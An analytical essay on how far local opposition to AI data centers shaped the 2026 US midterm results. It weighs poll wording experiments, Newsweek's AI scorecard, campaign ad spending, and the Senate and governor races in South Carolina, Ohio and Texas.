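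A voter whose main complaint was a higher electricity bill, and who blamed data centers for it, could reasonably have chosen either data centers or the cost of living as their one answer. Britschgi made this point in arguing that data centers mattered, and added that even 3 percent was a large increase on 2024, when hardly anyone would have named data centers. He is probably right about the increase, but it is better evidence of how quickly the issue arrived than of how many votes it moved.

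Cygnal's figure is the lowest of these, with 1 percent of respondents naming AI in general as the reason for their vote. Brent Buchanan, the firm's founder, presented it at a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election. As a Republican pollster, he may prefer an account of the defeat in which his side's support for data centers did little harm. But he also reported that respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

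Hart Research's 21-point figure instead measures the Democrats' advantage on data centers, which pollsters often call issue ownership. Voters can prefer Democrats on data centers by a wide margin and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Climate Power said that neither party had led on the issue in August and presented the change as proof that Democrats had won the argument.

The sponsor, Climate Power, backs Democrats and had a stake in that conclusion. In August it sent the party's campaign committees and likely presidential candidates a memo on how to use the backlash, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). Garin and Campbell (2026) wrote in *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns’ Messaging* that an earlier Hart survey for Climate Power and three allied groups was meant to show how messages on energy costs could help Democratic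 candidates win.

In the earlier survey, conducted in June, Democrats led in voting intention by 49 percent to 43 across 51 House districts that were competitive or leaned toward one party. Their 21-point lead on data centers was much bigger, which suggests that the issue favored them more than most issues did. The comparison is loose, since five months separate the surveys and the districts may not have been the same. Politico's polling, which had no such sponsor, points in the same direction. By October nearly half of Americans saw Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January.

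A single voter could fit nearly all of these results. A New Jersey Democrat, for example, might oppose a data center in her town and think her party would handle the matter better. She might rate corruption and prices as crucial and data centers as a major factor, but choose prices if she had to pick one issue. She would count among NBC's 56 percent and on the Democratic side of Hart's 21 points, but not among TrueDot's 3 percent, and she would have voted Democratic even if no data centers had ever been built.

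Politico came somewhat closer to asking about a change of vote. It described candidates to respondents and asked whether each candidate's position made them more or less likely to support that candidate. Forty-seven percent said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36 percent said this of a Republican. Thirty-nine percent said they would be less likely to back a Democrat who supported one, and 41 percent said this of a Republican.

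These answers overstate the effect because some people who say "more likely" would not change their vote. A committed Democrat can say she is more likely to vote for a Democrat who shares her opinion, even if she was already certain to. That may also explain why opposing data centers appeared to help Democrats more, since Democratic voters are the strongest opponents. The penalties for supporting a data center were nearly the same for both parties, at 39 and 41 percent.

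Politico reported that 46 percent of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers, so candidates could gain little from their position on the issue. These people could still have guessed the position from the candidate's party, especially since Trump openly favored data centers.

### The TrueDot experiment

An experiment in TrueDot's survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The firm divided its sample in half at random, so the two halves should contain similar shares of Democrats, people with high electricity bills, and every other kind of voter. Any large difference in their answers must then come from the questions.

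TrueDot asked the first half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some".

TrueDot first asked respondents in the second half whether candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It then asked those who said yes how much. Of everyone in this half, 33 percent said that data centers had influenced their vote.

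The difference is 24 points. If each half had about 976 people, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points, so the wording caused most of the difference.

Asking directly "how much" an issue influenced a vote implies that it had some influence. Respondents have to reject that assumption to say "none", and many people prefer a moderate, easily defended answer such as "some". The question also reminds them of a subject they may not have thought about in the voting booth. Anyone who dislikes data centers can recall that their candidate disliked them too and conclude that this must have affected their vote. The yes-or-no question, which survey researchers call a filter, removes much of this pressure by making "no" an ordinary answer.

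The lower figure is not necessarily the more accurate one. Some respondents may answer "no" to a filter question to avoid the follow-up questions that a "yes" would bring. Others may take "influence your vote" to mean "change your vote". A Democrat who cared about data centers but had never considered voting Republican could answer "no" on that reading and "yes" on another. The experiment shows that self-reported influence depends heavily on wording, but it does not show which wording is more accurate.

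OpenAI paid for the survey and depends on new data centers, so it had an interest in showing that high estimates of their importance are inflated. It would therefore be useful for a pollster without such a client to repeat the experiment. OpenAI's interest is less of a concern for the 24-point gap, because random assignment protects the comparison between the two halves whoever pays. It matters more for the 3 percent figure, which the choice of the other 14 issues on the list could have affected.

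Like TrueDot's first version, the Voter Poll's question asked voters to rate the importance of each issue without a filter question first. The results were nearly identical, at 56 and 57 percent. A filter would probably have lowered the Voter Poll's figure, though nobody can say by how much. It would presumably have lowered the figures for corruption and the cost of living too. The order of the issues is therefore more reliable than the percentages, and data centers came well below prices in every survey that compared the two.

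### How a small number of switchers moves the margin

An issue with low salience can still affect the result, because each voter who switches parties takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. In a hypothetical example, 100 voters would otherwise split evenly between the parties, but one votes Democratic instead of Republican because of data centers. The Democrats then lead 51 to 49, so a switch by 1 percent of voters has moved the margin by 2 points.

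A person who would have stayed home but votes for a Democrat moves the margin about half as much as a voter who switches from the Republican. Voters who want the tax revenue or construction work from a data center may switch the other way, so the effect on the margin depends on the net number of switchers.

Data centers would have had to switch about 7 percent of all voters from Republicans to Democrats to account for the whole Democratic lead of 14.2 points in the national House vote, and no survey suggests that they did. It is much easier to imagine that they switched 1 percent, which would account for 2 points of the lead.

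Enough Republicans opposed data centers to supply that 1 percent. Assuming for simplicity that Republicans made up a third of the electorate, the 62 percent of them who opposed a local data center would be about 21 of every 100 voters. If one in 20 of those opponents defected, they would be about 1 percent of the electorate, and CBS could still have correctly reported that nearly all Republican opponents stayed with their party.

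The 3 percent who named data centers as their top issue could have had an effect of similar size. If half of them would have voted Democratic anyway and half of the rest switched to the Democrats, that would be 0.75 percent of voters, enough to shift the margin by 1.5 points. Under less generous assumptions, the effect falls to a fraction of a point.

Surveys are poorly suited to detecting changes this small. In a poll of TrueDot's size, 1 percent of the sample is about 20 people, and the margin of error is a little over 2 points. The Voter Poll has enough respondents, but they rated issues and were not asked how they would have voted if data centers had never come up. Few people could have answered that question reliably anyway.

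An effect of 1 or 2 points could decide a race as close as the one in Minnesota's 1st district, which went to a recount, but not the race in most House districts, where one party wins by much more than that. A billboard for the Democrat in the Minnesota race, Jake Johnson, read, "We need lower prices, not data centers."

### A separate cause or part of the anger about prices

Johnson's slogan combines two complaints that analysts of the election have tried to separate. Data centers may have lost Republicans votes that prices alone would not have. Or they may have been the most visible part of a wider anger about the cost of living, in which case many of the same people would have voted the same way without them.

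Lundry preferred the second reading. He argued that voters cannot hold a referendum on grocery prices but can reject a 200-acre campus next to their neighborhood, especially if they expect it to raise their bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* called data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger disputes, such as those over inequality and the power of wealthy technology executives. CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic victory chiefly to the economy, saying that the issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later.

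There is good evidence that household bills affect opinions about data centers. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes an early-2026 survey with the same 37-to-28 split as Politico's January poll. Nearly a third of supporters changed their minds if a local data center would raise their household costs by $5 a month, and only a third remained in favor at $50. In Texas, 76 percent of voters told University of Houston pollsters that they expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. After the election, voters in Hart's survey blamed data centers for higher energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies or Trump.

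Consumer Reports found that about 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up. One American in five had cut back on groceries to pay the bill. Those households had a reason to vote against the party in power whether or not data centers had caused the increases.

Electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, but only 23 percent of respondents put them first. Another 15 percent put harms from AI first, 15 percent chose strain on the grid, and 13 percent chose water use. When the Massachusetts researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent described damage to the environment and 15 percent described noise and other harm to their quality of life. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*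 that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in September, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

Some of the anger was about a lack of control. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. Buchanan heard people in Cygnal's focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where nobody works. When moderators explained that data centers keep services like GPS and Netflix running, some participants replied that those services already worked well and asked why the country needed more data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world changing faster than they could control.

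Britschgi combines the two readings, arguing that anger about data centers fed the anger about prices. If he is right, some voters who named the cost of living were partly reacting to data centers, and the 3 percent figure is too low. If Lundry is right, some voters who called data centers a major factor were mainly angry about prices, and the 56 percent figure overstates the effect data centers had on their own, though both explanations could be true of different voters.

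The Voter Poll could help show whether opposition to data centers affected the vote separately from the cost of living, because the same people answered questions about data centers, prices and their vote. Analysts could compare voters of the same party who felt equally strongly about the cost of living, to see whether those who opposed data centers were more likely to vote Democratic. If they were not, the case for a separate effect would be much weaker. A difference would be harder to interpret, since some voters may have adopted their party's view of data centers during the campaign. A survey that interviewed the same people before and after the campaign could show whether they opposed data centers before they decided to vote Democratic.

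Either reading is compatible with an effect of a point or two, and neither makes data centers the main reason for a 14-point victory. But they differ on what might reduce the opposition. In October, Trump urged developers to pay a "dividend" to the communities that host them, and wrote that unpopular projects had become popular after a financial deal. A payment might win over people who mainly object to higher bills. It would do much less for those who object to water use or noise, or who think they weren't consulted.

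## Comparing winning and losing candidates

Surveys depend on voters knowing why they voted as they did. Election results avoid that problem, since an analyst can check whether candidates who favored data centers lost more often than those who opposed them. Two such comparisons appeared the day after the vote and suggested opposite conclusions. Newsweek found that most of the House Republicans who had lost were AI enthusiasts. Dave Vorland, in a post on X, found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising did worse than those who did not. Neither finding is strong evidence, mainly because the candidates in each comparison differed in too many other ways.

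### Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard

In September 2026 Newsweek rated the members of Congress on AI policy, from 1 (a "skeptic") to 5 (a "booster", who wants AI to advance faster). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the day's news, the scorecard covered 537 members and drew on their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements. Newsweek scored each member on safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, national security, and data centers.

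The parties were furthest apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, which includes competition with China, the averages were 4.4 and 3.9.

On November 4 Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI had been the most likely to lose.

The booster label seems to come from a member's overall score, so it is weak evidence of their position on data centers. A Republican could earn it by wanting light rules for AI companies and a hard line on China. The line between boosters and other members is also unclear. In the Newsweek article *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) described Senator Jon Husted of Ohio as having a mixed record on data centers, with a score of 3.2. Five days later,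 the magazine listed him among the boosters.

The Senate figures contain errors. Newsweek wrote that two of the five Republican senators who lost, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40 percent. One of the two it named, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not a senator. The article then added Darline Graham of South Carolina as a third case because she had received money from AI donors. Graham had no score because, as Rouhandeh had explained, she had only joined the Senate in July. Husted was therefore the only sitting senator in the article with a score, and his was close to the middle of the scale.

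The list was also out of date within days. Dan Sullivan's defeat in Alaska became clear only on November 17, and the Mississippi race was still undecided when the article appeared. In the House, Republicans have lost a net of at least 44 seats, nearly three times the 15 that Newsweek counted. Some of those seats had no incumbent running, and several states had redrawn their districts, so fewer than 44 incumbents were defeated. Even so, if another 15 incumbents lost and 11 of them were boosters, the share of boosters would fall from 87 to 80 percent. None of the 13 boosters on the list represents New Jersey's 2nd district, where Aronoff took the surprise result as a sign of the data centers' influence.

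### How many boosters chance would produce

The larger problem is that the 87 percent figure means little without the share of boosters among all the House Republicans who ran. If nearly all of them were boosters, nearly all the losers would be too, even if no voter cared about AI.

Suppose 200 House Republicans ran for reelection and 160 of them, or 80 percent, were boosters. (Both numbers are invented.) With 13 losses among the boosters and 2 among the other 40, the loss rates would be about 8 percent and 5 percent. One more defeat among the non-boosters would raise their rate to 7.5 percent and almost close the gap.

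If each of the 15 losers were drawn at random from a party in which 80 percent were boosters, the probability that all 15 would be boosters is 0.8 to the 15th power, or 3.5 percent. The probability of exactly 14 is 13.2 percent, and of exactly 13 it is 23.1 percent. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least as lopsided as Newsweek's about 40 percent of the time, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed 80 percent share.

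| Boosters among all House Republicans who ran (assumed) | Chance of 13 or more boosters among 15 losers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

Newsweek's article doesn't compare the losers with any other group, though the real share should be easy to count from its own scorecard. The share is probably well above half, since Republicans averaged more than 3, the midpoint, on both data centers and national security. But the averages don't show whether it is 60 percent, which would make Newsweek's result look meaningful, or 80 percent, which would not.

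Repeating the count with ratings from a source other than Newsweek would help, because a pattern that appeared in both sets would be harder to dismiss. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorts members, including 118 Republicans, by whether their views of AI are positive, negative or mixed. Its reporter emailed every member to ask whether the category was right, adjusted some after hearing back, and still called the method "inherently subjective". Newsweek's scores involve similar judgments about what counts as support for AI.

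The 15 losers came mostly from competitive seats, so they should be compared with other Republicans in such seats. Even the correct share for the whole party would be the wrong benchmark, because it includes Republicans in safe seats, who could praise data centers often and still win easily. Republicans in competitive seats may have been more or less enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

The losers' results were not independent either. Four of the 13 boosters (Rob Bresnahan, Brian Fitzpatrick, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry) represented Pennsylvania, where the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, was also on the ballot. Anything that hurt Republicans across the state would have hurt all four. Such clustering makes lopsided results more common than the table implies.

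The scorecard could also miss a real penalty for supporting data centers, because Newsweek compiled it in September, after vulnerable members had had months to distance themselves from the industry. Husted, for example, sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. If other vulnerable Republicans did something similar, their scores would understate how supportive they had been.

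A more informative test would use each candidate's vote share instead of wins and losses. Newsweek's comparison counts a Republican whose lead fell from 40 points to 15 as a winner, and one who went from 1 point ahead to 1 point behind as a loser. An analyst could measure how far each Republican fell behind the district's 2024 presidential result and check whether boosters fell further than skeptics in similar districts.

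Accounts that start from the winners have the same weakness. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, observed that candidates who backed state or national moratoriums won at all levels of government. In an election that Democrats won by 14 points, that would be true of almost any position popular among Democrats. Some supporters of a moratorium also lost. One was Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, where Democrats kept the seat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that he had endorsed a one-year halt to data center construction.

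### How much campaigns spent on data center ads

Estimates of the advertising run from $7.6 million to $140 million. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, gave the lowest in its post *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026). NPR used the same firm's data in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) but got a total six times as large. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, gave a figure in *The AI Election* (2026) for Democrats alone in the last days of the campaign. Newsweek published the highest figure after the vote.

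| Source | Period | Ads counted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | January to late August | Broadcast ads with data centers as a main issue | $7.6 million |
| MPR News | January to early September | Ads from either side that mention data centers, in races for governor and Congress | Over $45 million |
| Tech Oversight | Campaign to the end of October | Democratic ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, in over 130 races | About $60 million |
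| Newsweek | Whole campaign | Democratic and allied ads against data centers | $140 million |

The first two rows probably differ mostly because they use different definitions. AdImpact's staff tag each ad with up to three issues, so an ad about prices, corruption and health care with one line on data centers might not get a data center tag. NPR counted any ad that mentioned data centers. The $7.6 million also covers only broadcast airings.

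The $140 million figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Tech Oversight counted ads on a broader subject until almost election day and still reported less than half that amount. Newsweek may have included digital ads, state legislative races, or the full cost of every ad that mentioned data centers in passing, but it gave no source for the number. A safer estimate is that the Democratic side spent tens of millions of dollars, possibly as much as $140 million.

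Data centers were a small part of campaign advertising for most of the year. By late August they accounted for 0.25 percent of the spending that AdImpact had tagged by issue, which implies a total of about $3 billion. Even $140 million would be less than 5 percent of that total, which kept growing until November. But ads about data centers quickly became more common. AdImpact tracked 42 different broadcast ads on the subject in the first half of the year and 55 in July and August. By late September more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers, according to an Absecon Group analysis described in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

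Tech Oversight argued that the spread of these ads was evidence that they worked, because campaigns test messages before paying to air them and more than 130 had independently reached the same conclusion. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning large technology companies between 2020 and 2024.

That argument has some force, since campaigns don't usually spend scarce money on a message that polls badly. But the campaigns were less independent than it implies, because they share consultants, read the same polls and copy each other. And shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly, as Britschgi noted in Reason, and candidates had begun to talk about other things.

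### Vorland's comparison of Democratic candidates

Vorland's finding is more direct evidence of whether the ads worked. He combined advertising data with the election results and concluded that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Britschgi called this the only evidence against his view that data centers had mattered. In describing Vorland's post, Britschgi did not say how many races Vorland compared, how prominent data centers had to be in a candidate's ads, or what "worse" meant.

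The last of these matters most, because if Vorland compared shares of the vote, he could have found the same result even if every ad had helped. Democrats in safe seats have little reason to buy attack ads, and they win easily. The Bulwark reported during the campaign that the Democrats attacking data centers were increasingly those in competitive races.

In a simple example, one Democrat in a safe seat runs no data center ads and wins 70 percent of the vote. Another, in a competitive seat, runs the ads and wins 51 percent, when she would have won 49 percent without them. The ads gained her 2 points and the seat, but her vote share was still 19 points lower than the first candidate's.

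Comparing each Democrat's result with the party's previous result in the same district would remove much of this distortion, but not all of it. A struggling campaign may try a new message, and a Republican who sees data centers becoming a threat may spend more to defend the seat. In either case, the ads would coincide with a disappointing result without having caused it.

Britschgi argued instead that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing data centers once Republicans had turned against them too. There is good evidence that many Republicans did. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wanted to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives, though he had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development". In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran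 ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent. In Pennsylvania, the Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused the Democratic governor of welcoming developers too warmly. Abbott, Tiffany and Garrity all lost despite turning against data centers.

The explanation is incomplete. If both candidates oppose data centers, ads on the subject should make little difference, and Democrats who ran them should do about as well as other Democrats, not worse. For them to do worse, the ads would have to displace a better message, perhaps one about prices or the war, or the candidates would have to face harder races to begin with.

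If Britschgi's explanation is right, Democratic ads against data centers should have worked best where the Republican still openly supported building them, as Graham did in South Carolina. An analyst could test this by comparing those races with ones in which both candidates called for restrictions. Lundry found that candidates who ran against data centers did well, but most of his examples, from Ohio, Texas and elsewhere, were successful Democrats in a year when many Democrats succeeded.

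An experiment would give a clearer answer. A campaign or super PAC could pick some local television markets at random to receive a data center ad and show the others an ad of the same length about prices. Random choice would keep struggling campaigns from being concentrated in one group. Comparing two ads, rather than one ad with no ad, would also match the decision campaigns face about how to use the airtime they can afford.

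### Comparing places near data centers with places elsewhere

Local returns could show whether places with a new or proposed data center moved further toward Democrats than similar places without one. The national survey that the University of Massachusetts researchers cited in Talking Points Memo cannot show this.

The basic method is to compare changes. Imagine a county with a proposed data center where Republicans won by 20 points in 2024 and by 4 in 2026, a shift of 16 points. In a similar county without a project, the Republican lead fell from 20 points to 6, a shift of 14. The first 14 points reflect whatever moved both counties, such as Trump's unpopularity and gasoline prices. The remaining 2 are an estimate of what the project added. (These numbers, too, are only an illustration.)

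One such pair proves little, because the shifts in any two counties differ for many reasons. If similar counties typically differed by about 5 points, the average across 25 pairs would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take 100 pairs. Precincts, the small areas in which election officials count votes, would provide many more cases and let researchers check whether the effect faded with distance from the site. But neighboring precincts tend to shift together, so a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand independent cases would.

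Companies also choose data center sites deliberately, looking for cheap land, fiber-optic cables, spare capacity on power lines and officials willing to approve projects. Northern Virginia's data centers are in suburbs that were moving toward Democrats for years before the AI boom. In a simple comparison, that existing shift could look like an effect of the data centers. Elsewhere, developers have preferred rural areas, where Republicans' larger 2024 margins had more room to shrink.

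A better comparison would use places that developers wanted but did not choose or had not yet gotten to. Economists have studied large factories by comparing the county that won the plant with the runner-up. For data centers, the runners-up are often secret because companies ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, as the developer did in Harwood. Researchers could instead compare places where companies announced projects shortly before the election with places where they announced them shortly afterward. Both groups appealed to developers, but only voters in the first group knew about the projects when they voted. Researchers would have to check whether developers delayed the most controversial announcements until after the vote.

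Researchers could instead isolate the effect of electricity bills by comparing households on opposite sides of a boundary between two utilities. These households can live in the same congressional district and see the same ads but pay very different rates. If Republicans lost more ground where bills had risen faster, prices would be the likely reason. To connect the loss to data centers, researchers would have to choose utilities whose rates differed because of data center demand rather than storm damage or an expensive power plant.

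None of these comparisons would capture an effect that reached everyone. The PJM capacity price raised bills for households hundreds of miles from the nearest data center, and voters across the country saw the same news coverage. If anger about data centers changed votes equally in places with and without a project, comparing them would show no difference, even though Republicans had lost votes over the issue in both.

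## Campaigns in which data centers were an issue

National comparisons leave out most of the details of each race, including what the candidates promised and how their opponents answered. Accounts that credit data centers with Democratic victories often cite the Senate races in South Carolina and Ohio, the governor's race in Texas and a House race in southern New Jersey. Republicans held all four offices before the election, and Trump had won each state or district by more than 10 points in 2024.

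Those upsets look less extraordinary given the national shift. Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points in 2024, and Democrats led the House vote by 14.2 points in 2026, a change of almost 16 points. A state that Trump carried by 11 points would have gone to the Democrats by about 5 if it had moved as much as the country did.

### South Carolina

Annie Andrews, a pediatrician and the Democratic candidate for Senate in South Carolina, collected news reports about data centers in Spartanburg and Colleton County on a campaign website, Data Center Darline (2026). The name was her nickname for the incumbent, Darline Graham. In Spartanburg, NorthMark Strategies is turning a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory into a $2.8 billion computing center. Residents went to court, arguing that they never got a meaningful public review, and in August state regulators decided that the rules for public power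 plants did not cover the project. In Colleton County, farmers worried about their land and water, while other residents looked forward to the investment.

Graham had held the seat for less than four months. She took it in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham, who had represented South Carolina in the Senate for more than two decades. *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026) says that Trump "personally appointed" her. State governors fill Senate vacancies, so the formal decision was Governor Henry McMaster's, but Trump did back her for the Republican nomination.

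Andrews's website quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers", and linked to a Republican primary debate. That position kept Graham close to Trump while competing for Republican votes, but it was also hard to change before November.

One of the main charges on the Andrews campaign's website was that Graham, as one of her first acts in the Senate, had supported a bill giving data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. The articles it linked to are about the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025, a year before Graham took her seat, so she cannot have voted for it. The campaign may have meant a later bill, but it did not name one.

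Its claim about AI money was better founded. The campaign reported that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million to help Graham by late September. The donors it listed were OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who are also the main backers of Leading the Future. After the election, Newsweek put the AI money behind Graham at $4.5 million. The article called her both the biggest recipient of such money and one of the biggest, so her exact rank is unclear. Outside groups presumably spent most of the total on her behalf.

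Andrews's ads combined these points, presenting Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about promoting data centers than about her constituents' cost of living. On October 27, a week before the vote, Andrews went further and called for a moratorium, according to ABC Columbia's *U.S. Senate Democratic Nominee Dr. Annie Andrews calls for data center moratorium* (2026). Her campaign was already gaining ground by then. *Annie Andrews Interview* (Folks, 2026), from four days earlier, covered its late momentum but was otherwise about affordability. The call for a moratorium can't explain that momentum, but the "Data Center Darline" attacks, which began in September, could.

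Andrews led about 51 percent to 47 percent with roughly 86 percent of the expected vote counted, according to the NBC figures in Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). Trump had won the state by 17.9 points in 2024, so on that partial count the state swung about 22 points toward the Democrats, 6 more than the country as a whole.

Graham's weaknesses as a candidate may explain the extra 6 points. She had little time to build a following, and she owed her seat to her family name and to a president most voters disapproved of. The seat was also somewhat less safe than the presidential vote suggests, since Lindsey Graham had won by only 10.3 points in 2020, well short of Trump's later margin. The day after the election, WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) said the candidates' positions hit close to home for some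 voters. That is surely true near Spartanburg, but "some voters" could mean very few or enough to decide the race.

### Ohio

Data centers played a larger part in Ohio's Senate race than in any other major contest. The state has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most in the country, and held 21 of the local measures on November 3. Meta, Vantage and QTS have projects there, and Nvidia and OpenAI announced in August that they were joining another.

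Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, was Ohio's lieutenant governor until Governor Mike DeWine appointed him in January 2025 to the Senate seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, had represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms before losing narrowly in 2024.

Brown released two ads about data centers on July 20 (Parks 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*). Over the summer he spent millions of dollars on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In another ad, he said one of the world's largest data centers was being built in Wood County, in northwest Ohio, because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

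That phrase overstates Husted's power. The Ohio Tax Credit Authority, a state board, approves tax exemptions for data centers, so a lieutenant governor can't grant one alone. But the DeWine administration welcomed data centers while Husted was lieutenant governor, so Brown could fairly hold him partly responsible. The headline of Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* referred to a "data center mess he helped create".

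Republicans tried to limit the political damage. DeWine paused new tax exemptions in May, and Husted sponsored a bill to keep the cost of new power lines off household bills. Trump made this harder by saying on August 19 that he would "absolutely want" a data center if he were a mayor or governor, and by writing in a post that month that only communities wanting to be "backwards and poor" should refuse one.

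The best contemporary evidence that the attack was working comes from Husted's own side. In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, sent AI companies a private memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". Isenstadt obtained the memo for *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (2026), as did ABC News for *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). The committee wrote that Brown was using the issue "because it works" and that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It added that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid the next data center.

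The memo carries some weight because a party committee has access to private polling and little reason to overstate how well the other side's ads work. But the committee also used the memo to ask AI companies to persuade the public by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and the companies were more likely to pay for that the more dangerous the issue looked. Blaming data centers also shifted attention away from Trump, whom the committee could hardly blame in writing. The committee said its polling showed a "dead heat", but a Fox News poll from the same month had Brown ahead by 8 points.

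Brown won by about 5 points, as Lundry reported. Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so the state moved about 16 points toward the Democrats, as much as the country did.

Brown's margin improved by about 9 points from his 2024 race, while the Democratic margin in the national House vote improved by about 17. He lost in 2024 by a little under 4 points, as Trump won the state by 11. Data centers were not an issue in that race, and the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against him. Brown may have had less to gain because many Trump voters already supported him. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the data center ads gave him an unusual advantage.

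In the race for governor on the same ballot, Amy Acton won 52 percent against Vivek Ramaswamy, a result much like Brown's. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an AP report carried by PBS News, described hard-line stances on data centers as part of the platforms of the winning Democrats in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. Acton's result therefore doesn't show how a Democrat would have done without the issue.

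### Texas

Texas counties have almost no zoning power, so people outside city limits can't keep out a data center the way some Ohio townships can. They have to turn to the state government, which made the governor's race a natural place for the dispute. Texas also has a lot of data center construction, including the Stargate campus in Abilene. Republican officials elsewhere were in a similar position. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) cited the research firm Cleanview's estimate that three-quarters of the data centers under construction, and 80 percent of those in planning, were in predominantly Republican states.

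Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to halt approvals of new data centers until the legislature acted. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, the month the new governor takes office, so the halt might be short.

Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had once supported the industry uncritically, but in 2025 he signed a law that made very large new electricity users bear more of the cost of connecting to the grid and allowed the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. By August 2026 he also wanted to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives. A month later, Trump's pollster Tony Fabrizio advised Republican candidates to emphasize putting conditions on development, Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

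Abbott lost by about 53 percent to 46. Trump had carried Texas by nearly 14 points, so the state moved about 21 points toward the Democrats in the governor's race, 5 more than the country as a whole. Abbott might have lost by more without his late change of position.

The Senate result makes it harder to credit Hinojosa's promise to halt approvals with drawing Texans away from the Republicans. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, won on the same ballot by about 12 points, based on Mehlman's estimate that the state shifted almost 26 points from its 2024 presidential vote. Hinojosa's lead was about 5 points smaller. If her promise had been the reason for the shift, she should have had the larger lead.

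The comparison is imperfect because the two Democrats had different opponents. Abbott had been governor for almost 12 years and had won three elections for the office, so some voters probably stayed with him while abandoning other Republicans. Voters angry about data centers may also have supported both Democrats without distinguishing between them. Still, the 26-point shift in the Senate race suggests that much of what happened in Texas had causes well beyond Hinojosa's platform.

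### New Jersey's 2nd district

The 2nd district covers much of southern New Jersey, from Gloucester County to the shore. Its data center dispute is in Vineland, a city of about 62,000, where construction of a 300-megawatt facility began in 2025. Bayly Winder, a Democratic candidate for the House seat, spoke about the facility at a city council meeting on February 24, 2026 (Fox, 2026, *Inside the battle over data center development that's quietly reshaping N.J. politics*). Winder made opposition to the project a key part of his campaign. He also drove around with a nearly life-size cardboard cutout of the Republican incumbent, Jeff Van Drew, and pretended to debate it in front of voters, according to Winder for Congress' *The AI data center boom*.

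Democrats nominated Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May, instead of Winder, the Democrat most closely identified with the data center fight. Mullock beat Van Drew in November.

Van Drew conceded on election night, when Mullock led by nearly 5 points with 70 percent of the votes counted (Hayes and Yi, 2026, *Republican Jeff Van Drew concedes NJ congressional seat*). Trump had carried the district by more than 12 points in 2024 (Brodner, 2026, *U.S. Rep. Jeff Van Drew concedes to Democrat Zack Mullock*), so the shift was about 17 points, again close to the national one.

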